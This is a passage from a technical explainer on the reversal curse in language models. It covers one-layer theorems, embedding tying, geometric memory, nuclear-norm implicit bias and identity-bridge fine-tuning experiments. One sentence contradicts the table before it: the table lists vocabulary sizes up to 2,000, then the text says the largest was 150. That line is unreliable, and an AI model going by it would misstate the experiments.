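R₁ occurs in every sentence, whereas A starts only one. Tian and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training raises the attention score of a token that occurs with only one next token and lowers the score of a single token that occurs with several. Broadly, the gradient increases attention to the token whose row of Y contributes more to predicting the correct answer. A's row predicts B specifically, while R₁'s row is shared across every answer in the data. As attention moves towards A, f approaches A's one-hot vector, and the analysis reduces to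 the three-token case.

This argument is less secure than Theorem 3. Zhu and colleagues replace Y with a matrix W that has a separate row of logits for each possible answer, and they train those rows as independent weights. They show that this is close to training Y when c²(N − 1) is much smaller than 1, where c is the entry for R₁ in the vector f. But attention starts out equal, so c² starts at one half, and with the 340 training sentences in their main experiment, c²(N − 1) starts at about 170. The theorem about attention does not justify the approximation here, because it assumes long inputs and weak overlap, and neither holds for four-token sentences at the start of training. The approximation is good only after attention has moved almost entirely to A.

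The reverse half of the proof doesn't need the approximation. On the query "B R₁ R₂", the logits are a weighted sum of B's row and R₁'s row. B's row is zero, and A's entry in R₁'s row is negative because A is never a target. So the probability of A is below 1/M however the model divides its attention. Attention affects how well the model learns the forward fact, but in a single layer of this kind it cannot make up for the missing weight from B to A.

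### What merging the matrices leaves out

The most important assumption is that Y's entries are separate weights. A gradient step on A's row cannot change B's row if the two rows share no parameters, so the reverse half of Theorem 3 would hold for any lookup table.

In an actual transformer, the rows share parameters. The default configuration in *GPT-2*, Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used implementation of that model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers. A matrix Y for that vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion entries, but the formula U W_Vᵀ Uᵀ computes them all from about 39 million numbers, nearly all of them in the embeddings. Each of these numbers affects many entries of Y, so a step that raises the weight from A to B usually changes other weights too, possibly including the one from B to A.

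Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this. They stress that their theorems are about effective weights rather than a model's actual parameters, and that the weights in the two directions may be related because both depend on the same embeddings. They argue that the relation is weak, citing their theory and experiments. The bilinear theorem supports this claim for fixed, nearly orthogonal embeddings, but Theorem 3 does not, because it assumes that the weights are unrelated. Ma and colleagues relax one part of the assumption by training the output and value matrices separately.

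Theorem 3 cannot separate the loss's contribution to the reversal curse from that of the embeddings, because it assumes a forward loss and also treats embeddings as one-hot. The forward loss gives a gradient for A's row, and the one-hot assumption confines the update to that row.

### Chains of facts

The same method gives a result about chains. Suppose the training data contain "A → B" and "B → C", and the test is "A ⇝ C", where ⇝ means that A leads to C indirectly. Training raises the weights from A to B and from B to C but not the weight from A to C, which Zhu and colleagues call intransitivity. By their Theorem 4, the probability of C after "A ⇝" is at most 1/M. It tends to zero, since the model ignores ⇝ and gives B more and more of the probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is one reason models need chain-of-thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps, because a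 model that first writes B can go on to C. The theorem shares the weakness of Theorem 3, because a model that ignores the relation token could not learn to distinguish ⇝ from →. In experiments, deep transformers also failed on held-out chains when every entity was a separate token. They succeeded when each entity had two tokens, one of them shared by all three entities in its chain.

### The same test in deep transformers

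The 24-layer transformer trained on 200 pairs avoids most of these simplifications. It has residual connections, trainable embeddings and many layers in which the relation token can change how the model uses the entity. Zhu and colleagues gave it an 800-token vocabulary, with one token for each entity, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The 140 complete and 60 incomplete pairs made 340 training sentences.

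On the missing sentences, the model did no better than chance, and the probability of the correct answer stayed at its initial level or fell during training. We would expect a fall if the model learns which tokens can be answers, because the correct answers to all 60 test questions are never-target tokens. So a model that had partly learned the inverse relation might still score badly, having also learned that these 60 tokens are never the answer.

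Zhu and colleagues also looked for weight asymmetry in the trained network by giving it a single entity, without a relation token, and recording the logits of all possible partners. For pairs trained in both directions, the correct partner's logit was large both ways, while for the other pairs it was large in the trained direction and close to zero in the reverse. This matches the pattern in Lemma 2 and shows that weight asymmetry is not limited to one-layer models with merged matrices. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a low logit for the correct reverse answer is nearly the same thing as the reversal curse itself, and any explanation of the curse would predict it.

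They repeated the experiment with other settings, changing one property at a time.

| Property | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Layers | 12, 24, 48 |
| Vocabulary size | 20, 50, 200, 800, 2,000 |
| Information about token positions | none, absolute, relative |
| Tokens per entity | 1, 2, 3 |
| Token and position embeddings | trainable, frozen |

The reversal curse appeared in every case. Some of the tests were very small, with only one held-out sentence for a vocabulary of 20 and four for a vocabulary of 50. The largest vocabulary size was 150.

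The runs with longer entities cover a case that the theory leaves out, in which different entities can share tokens, as the names of two people called Daphne do. The tests had 120 and 50 held-out sentences. The overlap did not help, but unlike in the successful chain experiment, a shared token did not mark which entities belonged together.

The reversal curse appeared whether the embeddings were frozen or trainable. It therefore does not depend on changes to the embeddings during training, and allowing those changes is not enough to prevent it.

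The model did succeed when the forward fact was part of the input. For this test, Zhu and colleagues trained on seven-token sentences of the form "A R B ⇔ B R⁻¹ A", where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R and ⇔ marks the two halves as equivalent. They paired each of 100 or 200 A tokens with ten B tokens, then trained on seven of those pairs and held out three. The model correctly predicted the last token of the held-out sentences. But the last token always matches the first, so the model could have copied it without learning anything about inverse relations.

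These experiments do not show that deep transformers cannot learn to reverse facts. With 140 examples, a large network can memorise both directions without learning a rule. Kim, Kim and colleagues got some of their models to infer withheld family relations by increasing the weight decay, and Wang and Sun obtained reversal with concept-level inputs. Strong weight decay was evidently not enough by itself, since Zhu and colleagues saw no reversal with a coefficient of 0.9. The family data were much richer, with eight interlocking relations compared with two in Zhu and colleagues' data.

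Zhu and colleagues do not state whether their GPT-2-style models had tied embeddings, but they used the Hugging Face implementation, which ties them by default, so they were probably tied. If so, the reversal curse appeared even though each entity had the same vector as input and as output, both when the vectors were trained and when they were frozen.

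## How fixed, separate and shared embeddings affect the reverse direction

With fixed embeddings, a forward update reaches the reverse query only through chance overlaps between vectors. Real models usually train their embeddings. Some tie them, using one vector per token for both input and output, while others give each token separate input and output vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models as having tied embeddings. Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters use separate ones.

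With separate input and output embeddings, a model of any depth can be unable to output a source it was never trained to predict. Tying the embeddings removes that obstacle, but whether tying helps depends on the weights between the input and output.

### Swapping two output vectors

The obstacle follows from a short argument about the training procedure, though the argument is not a published theorem. Suppose two directors, Daphne and Miles, each appear in training only as the source of a fact. The argument has four premises.

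1. The network turns its input into a vector h, and the logit of a token is the inner product of h with that token's output vector. The input vectors are separate weights.
2. The output vectors of Daphne and Miles start as independent random draws from the same distribution.
3. Neither name is ever the correct next token in training.
4. The training procedure applies the same rule to every output vector, as gradient descent, Adam and weight decay all do.

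Suppose Daphne starts with the output vector v₁ and Miles with v₂, and a second training run is identical except that these two vectors are swapped. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the log of the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens, minus the logit of the correct token. Neither director is ever the correct token, so their output vectors appear only in the sum, which stays the same when two of its terms are swapped. Both runs therefore have the same loss and the same gradient for every other weight, and v₁ and v₂ each receive the same update in both runs. After one step the runs still differ only by the swap, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

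Given "Journey directed-by", the two finished models compute the same h, so Daphne's logit in one run equals Miles's logit in the other. Since both starting points were equally likely, Daphne has a 50% chance of outscoring Miles, even though she directed the film.

The same holds for any number of never-target tokens. The main experiment by Zhu and colleagues held out 60 pairs. Among 60 never-target tokens, the right source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it comes first one time in 60, and its mean reciprocal rank within the group is 0.078. The argument covers only the ranking among never-target tokens, but training pushes their scores down, so the right source is unlikely to outrank tokens that have been targets.

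This argument does not limit what the network stores about Daphne as an input. Its layers may connect her closely with Journey, and h may carry that connection, but training provides no evidence of which output vector is hers. Adding layers does not help, and neither does training on more pairs in both directions, as long as Daphne is never a target. Any loss that treats all wrong answers alike leads to the same result, not just cross-entropy.

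The argument also applies to facts in the prompt. If "Daphne directed Journey" were in the prompt, the two runs would still compute the same h, so the model could not reliably copy her name. GPT-3 reversed such statements almost perfectly, so at least one premise must be false for GPT-3. It is probably the third, because the pieces of an invented name occur as targets throughout ordinary text.

### Where the argument stops

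The first premise no longer holds when embeddings are tied. Swapping the output vectors of Daphne and Miles now swaps their input vectors too, so the model receives a different vector for Daphne in "Daphne directed Journey" and training proceeds differently. What the model learns about Daphne as an input can then affect her score as an output.

The third premise fails when a name's tokens are also prediction targets elsewhere in the training data. If the data contain "the actor Daphne Barrington", training on that phrase has already made the output vectors for her name differ from those of other names. Predicting a name at the start of a sentence does less to distinguish its vectors. If Daphne and Miles each open one sentence, with nothing before the name, their output vectors appear symmetrically in the loss over the whole dataset, so the swap still changes nothing when each gradient step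 uses all the data.

A model can fail on the reverse direction even when the argument doesn't apply to it. In one dataset used by Coda-Forno and colleagues, with 1,000 entities and 20 relations, the held-out sources are targets in many other facts, yet models trained on next-token prediction scored close to 0% on the reverse queries. The GPT-2-style models of Zhu and colleagues also failed, although they probably had tied embeddings. The argument therefore gives one sufficient cause of the reversal curse, and these cases must have other causes.

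### Never-target vectors drift together

Published results close to the exchange argument concern symbols that are new to a model, not reversed facts. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that fully connected networks cannot generalise to unseen symbols on a family of reasoning tasks, however much data they train on. Their proof also relies on symmetry. Swapping the symbols in the data changes the trained network in the corresponding way.

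Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved something stronger about output vectors. Let Wᵢ and Wⱼ be the output vectors of two tokens that are never the correct answer. After one step of gradient descent with weight decay, the distance between them is at most

(1 − λη + η r² p) times the distance before

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, η is the step size, r is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The vectors move closer together whenever r²p is smaller than λ. This happens once the model fits its data well, because p then approaches zero. If λ is 0.1, η is 0.001 and p is negligible, the distance halves about every 7,000 steps. The result holds for any network that keeps the final vector's length bounded, even if all its other weights are changing.

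In this setting, the output vectors of tokens that are never targets are interchangeable and also become nearly identical. The model then gives all these tokens nearly the same score for every input, which makes it still harder to pick out one of them.

Lazić and colleagues saw this collapse in 10-layer transformers trained on logic problems with 100 tokens held out. They used AdamW, which the theorem does not cover. When the last layer normalised its output, the held-out vectors became strongly correlated even without weight decay. They also found the collapse in Gemma 3, whose vocabulary includes 99 unused tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.78 between unused tokens and 0.09 between ordinary ones in the one-billion-parameter version, and 0.24 and 0.01 in the 27-billion-parameter version.

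These models have tied embeddings, but the unused tokens never occur as inputs, so only the output side of training affects them. Daphne does occur as an input. The theorem applies to her in full if her input and output vectors are separate, but it doesn't apply if they are tied, because training on her name as an input then also changes her output vector.

Keeping the embedding vectors distinct is not enough for reversal. When Lazić and colleagues froze all embeddings at their random starting values, their models could use unseen symbols in logic problems. Zhu and colleagues also tried frozen embeddings, but the reversal curse remained. In a logic problem the model has to copy the symbol from the prompt, whereas in a reverse query it has to recall the name from its weights.

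### Letting tied embeddings learn

We can see what tying can do by making the bilinear model's embeddings trainable. If u_x is Daphne's vector and u_y is Journey's, the forward logit is u_xᵀ Θ u_y and the reverse logit is u_yᵀ Θ u_x. We hold Θ fixed for now.

A training step on "Daphne Journey" changes the embeddings in two ways. On the output side, it moves Journey's vector so that Journey scores higher when the input is Daphne. On the input side, it moves Daphne's vector so that the model predicts Journey better from it. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied model, OLMo-1B, from scratch, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient, measured by its norm, over the first 1,000 steps.

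The slope of the forward logit with respect to u_y is Θᵀu_x. If p is the current probability of Journey given Daphne, output-side learning gives

u_y ← u_y + η (1 − p) Θᵀ u_x

Putting the new u_y into the formulas for the two logits gives

change in forward logit = η (1 − p) · u_xᵀ ΘΘᵀ u_x

change in reverse logit = η (1 − p) · u_xᵀ Θ² u_x

The forward change is never negative, because u_xᵀ ΘΘᵀ u_x is the squared length of Θᵀu_x. The reverse change contains the inner product of Θᵀu_x and Θu_x, which can have either sign. Both formulas leave out the movement of the other candidates' vectors, which is small when the vocabulary is large and the model has learned little.

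When the average of the candidates' vectors is close to zero, input-side learning changes the reverse logit in proportion to u_yᵀ Θ² u_y, so the direction of the change also depends on Θ.

Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part K, which equals minus its transpose. Writing Θ as S + K gives

u_xᵀ Θ² u_x = |S u_x|² − |K u_x|²

The reverse logit therefore rises if the symmetric part of Θ acts more strongly on Daphne's vector, and falls if the antisymmetric part does. The next table gives the changes for five kinds of matrix, in units of η(1 − p), with Θ scaled so that Θᵀu_x has length 1.

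| Matrix Θ | Change in forward logit | Change in reverse logit |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 1 |
| Antisymmetric | 1 | −1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1 | 0 |
| Independent random entries, d = 1,024 | about 1 | typically ±0.03 |
| Learned from forward pairs with orthogonal embeddings | 1 | 0 |

The reverse direction gains as much as the forward one if Θ is symmetric and loses as much if Θ is antisymmetric. In the antisymmetric case, learning that Daphne leads to Journey makes Daphne a worse answer to the reverse query. A random Θ has symmetric and antisymmetric parts of about equal strength, so their effects on the reverse direction nearly cancel. The remaining effect is about 1/√d in size, like the chance overlap between two fixed random embeddings, and neither reliably ranks the right name above the others. Making the embeddings trainable and tied is therefore not enough by itself to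 teach the reverse direction.

The last row matters most, because Θ is also trained. Suppose it starts near zero and training on forward pairs adds an outer product u_x u_yᵀ for each. Then Θ² chains two facts, leading from Daphne to Journey and then to whatever follows Journey. No training fact starts with Journey, so the chain ends there and u_xᵀ Θ² u_x is zero. Output-side learning only makes Journey's vector longer. This agrees with the theorem of Ma and colleagues that, under their assumptions, training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block of the corresponding matrix at zero.

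Training on other pairs in both directions does not change this. It makes Θ symmetric on those pairs' embeddings, but Journey's vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the chain from Daphne still stops at Journey. This may be why training the embeddings made so little difference in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, although their networks had many more layers than the bilinear model. Tied embeddings help only if Θ has a symmetric part that acts on the entities in the new fact, and training on forward facts does not produce one.

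### When both directions share one score

If Θ is the identity, the simplest symmetric matrix, the logit is u_x · u_y in both directions, so training on the forward fact raises both logits by the same amount at every step. The probabilities can still differ, because Daphne and Journey compete with different tokens.

But this model tends to repeat its input. When the input is Daphne, the score of Daphne is u_x · u_x, the squared length of its vector, and Journey can score higher only if Journey's vector is longer. When the input is Journey, Daphne can score higher than Journey only if Daphne's vector is longer. These conditions can't both hold, so for at least one query the top answer is the input or some other wrong token. For example, if u_x is (1, 0) and u_y is (2, 0), the input Daphne gives Journey a score of 2 and Daphne a score of 1, but the input Journey gives Daphne 2 and Journey 4.

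An identity term helps when the task is to repeat a token. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to copy a symbol they have not seen in training. Adding a trainable multiple of the identity to the product of each attention head's value and output matrices fixed this. With tied embeddings, that term carries a token's input vector directly to the output layer, where the same vector is used to score that token.

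A different symmetric matrix can stop the repetition. Let u_x be (1, 0) and u_y be (0, 1), and let Θ swap the two coordinates. Each token then gives its partner a score of 1 and itself a score of 0, so both queries return the right answer. Unlike the identity, this Θ has a negative eigenvalue, so it reverses some vectors, such as (1, −1).

Because both matrices are symmetric, neither can express which way a relation runs.

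### Lookup tables and geometric memory

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes associative memory from geometric memory. These correspond, respectively, to the two extremes of learning Θ with fixed embeddings and learning embeddings with Θ = I. In associative memory, embeddings are arbitrary and nearly orthogonal, and a matrix stores which tokens go together. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the information. Entities close together in the network of facts get similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same training example.

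The main test uses a graph with many separate paths leading out from one central node. A 12-layer transformer with tied embeddings learned the links between neighbouring nodes as two-token examples. It was also trained on some of the paths to write out the full path from the centre when given the node at the end. On paths held out from this second task, it scored up to 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The first step is the hardest because the model must choose among thousands of branches before writing any intermediate nodes. It could do this because the first and last nodes of the same path had similar embedding vectors. With frozen embeddings, the same architecture failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

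Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that gradient descent could build the lookup table in two steps in small networks with frozen embeddings, while geometric memory took around 100 steps or more to form when the embeddings could change. Ease of learning therefore doesn't explain why gradient descent produces geometric memory instead of a lookup table. They also ruled out several other simple explanations, including limited capacity and weight decay, and left the cause an open question.

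The simplest model in the paper has tied embeddings and no layer between them, so it is the Θ = I model and, as expected, gives high scores to repeating the input. Deeper models, and models with separate embeddings, sometimes learned a zigzag arrangement instead. Along some directions, neighbours were far apart and nodes two steps apart were close together. These directions have negative eigenvalues, like the coordinate swap above, and they lower the score for repeating the input. The zigzag usually disappeared when the training data included examples of a node followed by itself, since repetition was then sometimes correct.

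#### What happens without reversed links

In most of these experiments, the training data contained every link in both directions, to avoid the reversal curse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained with links in one direction only, and the outcome depended on the graph's size.

On small graphs, a one-layer transformer with tied embeddings still developed the geometry. The bilinear derivation suggests this is because the residual connection carries the last input token's vector directly to the output. In a two-token example, that token is the node itself. With tied embeddings, this direct path adds an identity term to Θ, so training on a forward link should also raise the reverse score. But similar vectors do not guarantee that the model ranks the right predecessor first.

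On large graphs, the model did badly at writing paths in either direction when it had only links pointing away from the centre. Writing a path back towards the centre is easy for a model that can recall each node's predecessor. With only links pointing towards the centre, the model learned to write paths in that direction on the smaller of these graphs, but it failed at writing them outwards.

The exchange argument does not apply to this failure. The embeddings were tied, and every node except the centre is a target in the outward links, so neither separate vectors nor tokens that are never targets can explain why the backward task failed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing links harm either the geometry or the model's ability to retrieve facts from it, but do not decide which.

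Geometric memory also helps less in the usual reversal experiments. It is useful when facts overlap, because the model can then place an entity by its indirect connections, but separate director-film pairs have none. A construction by Noroozizadeh and colleagues stores links between two groups with Θ = I. Applied to one-to-one pairs, it gives Daphne and Journey exactly the same vector, so given either one, the model scores it and its partner equally. The researchers themselves consider associative memory sufficient to explain how transformers store disjoint facts.

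### Families with interlocking relations

Kim and colleagues tested facts that do overlap, using 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members over three generations and 36 facts. For half of the families, the training data left out the 12 father and mother facts.

Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers with 12 layers each, using three random seeds for each of nine weight decay settings from 0 to 6. All the models with weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the withheld facts, while some models with higher settings succeeded. Zhu and colleagues tried a coefficient of 0.9 without success, which fits this pattern, although the same coefficient can have different effects in different training runs.

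Kim and colleagues compared models scoring above 98% with models scoring below 40%. Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so a model that recognised the family and the sex of the parent but guessed among the three would score about 33%. The models below 40% may therefore have been doing little more than this.

The comparison used probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal vectors to find out what they encode. For a relation such as "husband", one probe predicted the husband's vector by applying a linear map to the wife's, and another by adding a fixed vector to it. A third, bilinear probe scored pairs of people with sᵀ M o. The researchers fitted the bilinear probe on 125 families and tested it on another 125. In the successful models, its accuracy rose above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while the other two stayed near or below one third. In the failed models, all three did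 poorly.

The fitted matrices also followed rules that would help with reversal. In the successful models, the transpose of the "husband" matrix worked as a matrix for "wife", and vice versa. The same was true of "sister" and "brother". Multiplying matrices combined their relations, so the matrices for "husband" and "mother" together identified fathers. Kim and colleagues did not test a transpose between parents and children, the relations they had withheld. That test would be less clear-cut because the inverse of "son" can be either "father" or "mother".

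Using transposed matrices for the two directions avoids the problem with a symmetric Θ, as the derivation for tied embeddings shows. If the forward query uses a matrix F and the reverse query uses a matrix R, output-side learning changes the reverse logit by η(1 − p) times u_xᵀ F R u_x. This gives the earlier Θ² term when R is the same as F. If R is instead the transpose of F, the term becomes u_xᵀ FFᵀ u_x, which is never negative and makes the reverse change equal to the forward change. The two logits then rise together, and F can be as asymmetric as the relation requires.

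This fits the results of the editing experiments. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe closely tracked how well an edited husband fact carried over to related facts, with a linear fit explaining about 94% of the variation (R² = 0.939). But this is a correlation, and weight decay and the random seed may have produced both the bilinear structure and the better generalisation. Nobody has removed the structure from a successful model, or built it into a failed one, to see whether reversal changes. Edits worked best at layers 1 to 4, whereas the probes worked best at layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to come before the layers where the structure is complete.

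The training data also made the task easier than a standard reversal test. The withheld parents are targets in the husband and wife facts, and because first names come from a pool of 100 for each sex, the same first-name tokens are also targets in many other families. The third premise of the exchange argument therefore fails, whether or not the models had tied embeddings.

The format of the documents may have helped too. Each document lists all the training facts about one family in random order. The documents average about 318 tokens and the models can read 1,024 at once, so a fact and its inverse often appear together in the model's input. In the complete families, a model could learn to predict a father from a son fact earlier in the same document. Models in the standard reversal experiments can't learn this way because the two directions are in separate documents.

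Kim and colleagues fitted the bilinear probe only to families whose facts had all been in the training data. The probe also takes both people's vectors from places where their names already appear in the text. To answer a reverse query, a model has to produce a name that is not in the text, and the probe does not show how the middle-layer vectors connect to the vectors that score possible outputs.

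## Factorized weights and the solution that gradient descent prefers

Zhu and colleagues proved their one-layer theorem for a single merged matrix, but a transformer trains separate output and value matrices. The product of these two matrices is the same kind of table of effective weights, so the factorized model can represent the same facts as the merged one, but gradient descent arrives at a different table. Factorizing alone does not remove the reversal curse. However, a factorized model can learn the reverse direction from forward facts combined with uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", while a merged model cannot.

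### Implicit bias and the size of the weights

A model usually has many more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. Gradient descent tends to reach a particular kind of setting, and this tendency is called its implicit bias.

With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent tends in the limit towards the smallest weights, up to an overall scale, that make every training margin at least 1. A margin is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Once every training margin is positive, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their relative sizes settle. The examples with the smallest margins account for most of the remaining loss, so later steps mainly raise those margins.

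"Smallest" refers to the sum of the squares of the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. These are the entries of W if the matrix is merged, or the entries of the output and value matrices W_O and W_V if it is factorized as W = W_O W_Vᵀ. For single numbers with w = ab, the smallest possible value of ½(a² + b²) is |w|, which occurs when a and b have the same absolute value. Factorizing the weight therefore changes the measure of its size from w² to |w|.

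For a matrix, the role of |w| is played by the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. The sum of the squared entries of W equals the sum of its squared singular values. When W is the product of W_O and W_V, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the two factors' squared entries is the sum of W's singular values, called the nuclear norm. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same nuclear norm as one with 2 and 0, but their sums of squares are 2 and 4. Minimizing the nuclear norm is therefore more likely than minimizing the sum of squares to produce a table in which a few patterns recur across many rows and columns.

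### Inferring facts that training left out

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that this difference can determine whether a one-layer model infers facts it has never seen. In their task, everyone who lives in a given city speaks the same language. The training data contain everyone's city but only some people's language, and the model must predict the language of the rest.

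Both versions were trained on data about 80 people in 20 groups of four, with the language given for only one person in each group. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorized model inferred the missing languages. The weights from the other 60 people to the languages were zero in the merged model, while in the factorized model they resembled the weights from the 20 people whose language was given.

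Huang and colleagues proved that the merged solution gives the correct language a margin of zero over the other languages. Under some regularity conditions, the factorized solution gives it a margin of at least

√(number of people per group with a known language / number without), up to a maximum of 1

In this experiment, that is √(1/3), or about 0.58, when every training margin is at least 1. In the merged model, the unused weights stay at zero because any other value would add to the sum of squares. The nuclear norm can be smaller when the columns for people whose language was left out repeat the pattern in the other columns.

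Huang and colleagues also proved that the merged model fails when attention is trainable. Its test loss never falls below that of a uniform guess among the languages, which is about 3.0 for 20 languages. They did not extend the factorized result to trainable attention. They caution theorists about merging the matrices, a common simplification.

The factorized model can link the two facts even when they have no real connection. In the same study, five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned invented associations, such as one between the sport people play and the music they listen to. After fine-tuning on four complete examples per group, the models often extended these associations to new people. For Llama-3-8B, the associated kind of music ranked on average 0.63 places below the top among ten candidate answers.

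### A two-by-two illustration

The following illustration applies the two norms to reversal, with a single pair and no relation tokens. It is not a published result. Columns are inputs and rows are outputs, as in the matrices of Ma and colleagues but unlike in the earlier tables, where they are swapped.

| | Input Daphne | Input Journey |
|---|---|---|
| Output Daphne | 0 | x |
| Output Journey | 1 | 0 |

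Training on the forward fact requires the 1 but does not constrain x, the reverse weight. The singular values are 1 and |x|, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0. Adding the identity facts that Daphne is Daphne and Journey is Journey turns the two zeros into ones. The next table compares the norms for several values of x.

| Reverse weight x | Nuclear norm, forward only | Sum of squares, forward only | Nuclear norm, with identity | Sum of squares, with identity |
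|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.236 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.062 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 5.25 |

With the identity entries, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1. All four entries are then 1, so the two columns are identical and one singular value is zero. The sum of squares is smallest at x = 0 with or without those entries, so the identity facts don't change the preferred x for a merged matrix.

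The gradient steps show where the reverse weight comes from. In a factorized model with one-hot tokens, each entity has an input vector (its row of W_V) and a separate output vector (its row of W_O), and an effective weight is the inner product of the two. Each training example moves one input vector and one output vector towards each other:

1. "Daphne directed Journey" brings together Daphne's input vector and Journey's output vector.
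2. "Daphne is Daphne" brings together Daphne's input vector and Daphne's output vector.
3. "Journey is Journey" brings together Journey's input vector and Journey's output vector.

Journey's input vector is now close to Journey's output vector, which is close to Daphne's input vector, which is close to Daphne's output vector. This makes the weight from Journey as input to Daphne as output positive, although no example contained that pair. In a merged matrix, the weights for the four input-output pairs are separate numbers, so raising three does not raise the fourth.

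### The two theorems

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) introduced the identity bridge in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They designed it for two-hop reasoning, in which a model follows a chain of facts from A through B to C. They traced models' failures on this task to the lack of any connection between B as an output and B as an input, so they added examples that map B to itself. Ma and colleagues applied the idea to reversal.

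The model has one layer, one-hot embeddings for the entities, and equal attention to the entity and relation tokens. Training updates only W_O and W_V. The forward relation has its own vector, the reverse relation has the negative of that vector, and the identity relation has the zero vector. The training data contain N ≥ 2 pairs.

Theorem 3.3 shows that when a model trains on forward facts alone, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm gives the correct source a margin of exactly zero over every other source on the reverse query. The exchange argument for separate input and output vectors leads to the same conclusion, because the sources never appear as targets in training. Sharing parameters between the two directions is therefore not enough to prevent the reversal curse.

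Theorem 3.4 shows that adding the identity bridge for all entities gives the correct answer to the reverse query a positive margin over every other entity, including the one in the question.

The proofs start from the fact that exchanging two pairs leaves the training problem unchanged. If the best matrix is unique, it must therefore treat all pairs alike. For ten pairs, this reduces the matrix's 420 entries to ten unknown constants. One of them is the reverse weight, measured as the correct source's lead over the other sources. Ma and colleagues write the nuclear norm in terms of these constants, and the norm from the two-by-two illustration appears N − 1 times in their formula.

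They then prove Theorem 3.4 by contradiction. If the reverse weight were zero or negative, the nuclear norm would be at least 4N − 2. But a matrix with forward, reverse and identity weights all equal to 1 meets every training condition, and its nuclear norm is at most 3N − 1. The matrix that meets the conditions with the smallest nuclear norm must therefore have a positive reverse weight.

The reverse weight is smaller in the full problem than in the illustration, because the full problem also includes the relation tokens and the competition between directors and films. Solving the full problem for ten pairs gives a reverse weight of about 0.44 when the forward and identity weights are 1.

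The theorems describe the best matrix, but there is no proof that gradient descent always finds it. For factorized weights, Huang and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. They conjecture that it reaches the true minimum under mild assumptions. Earlier work had proved this for problems with two classes. Ma and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the best matrix is unique.

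These gaps made no visible difference in an experiment that trained the one-layer model on ten pairs. With forward facts alone, the model's mean reciprocal rank on the reverse queries stayed near its starting level. Adding the identity bridge made the model generalise to all the reverse queries, and its learned weights matched the theorems.

### The assumption that supplies the inversion

The most questionable assumption is that the reverse relation's vector is the negative of the forward relation's vector. The reverse relation never occurs in the training data of Theorem 3.4, so the meaning of "directed-by" comes from the assumed minus sign and not from anything the model could learn from the data.

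In the solution for ten pairs, training makes the forward relation raise every film's logit by 2 relative to every director's. Reversing the forward vector makes "directed-by" raise every director's logit by 2 relative to every film's. Without this shift, the model would repeat the film, because the identity examples trained it to map Journey to Journey. The next table shows the outcome for different reverse vectors when every training margin is at least 1.

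| Vector of "directed-by" | Daphne's logit minus Journey's, given "Journey directed-by" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the forward vector | 1 | Daphne |
| Half of minus the forward vector | 0 | tie |
| Zero, as for the identity relation | −1 | Journey |
| A separate vector that training never uses | −1 | Journey |

In all four cases, Daphne leads the other directors by about 0.44. The identity bridge therefore teaches the model which director belongs with which film, which forward training alone fails to do. But the model names a director, instead of repeating the film, only because of the assumption about the relation vectors. The one-layer experiment cannot test this assumption, because Ma and colleagues set the vectors by hand.

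They defend it as a simplified picture of what pretraining produces, citing the result that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". That result is about differences between word vectors and does not show that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are opposites. Huang and colleagues provide better support. They solved a small version of their task and found that the learned vectors for its two relations pointed in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues found that relation tokens mainly select which set of entities the answer comes from. In both studies, however, each relation had its own training examples.

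### Fine-tuning a language model

Ma and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with one billion parameters. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples, and did the same for 100 parents and children. The plainest version of the training data follows Theorem 3.4 directly:

- The husband of Alice is Bob.
- The name of Alice is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

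The model never learned to answer the test question, "The wife of Bob is?". By the end of training, it repeated the name in the question, here Bob, about 60% of the time. The one-layer model makes the same mistake when the reverse vector is not opposite enough, so the assumption may well be false for this model. A simpler explanation is that the model may just have learned to repeat a name from the question, as two of the three training sentences do.

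A rephrased version worked much better:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

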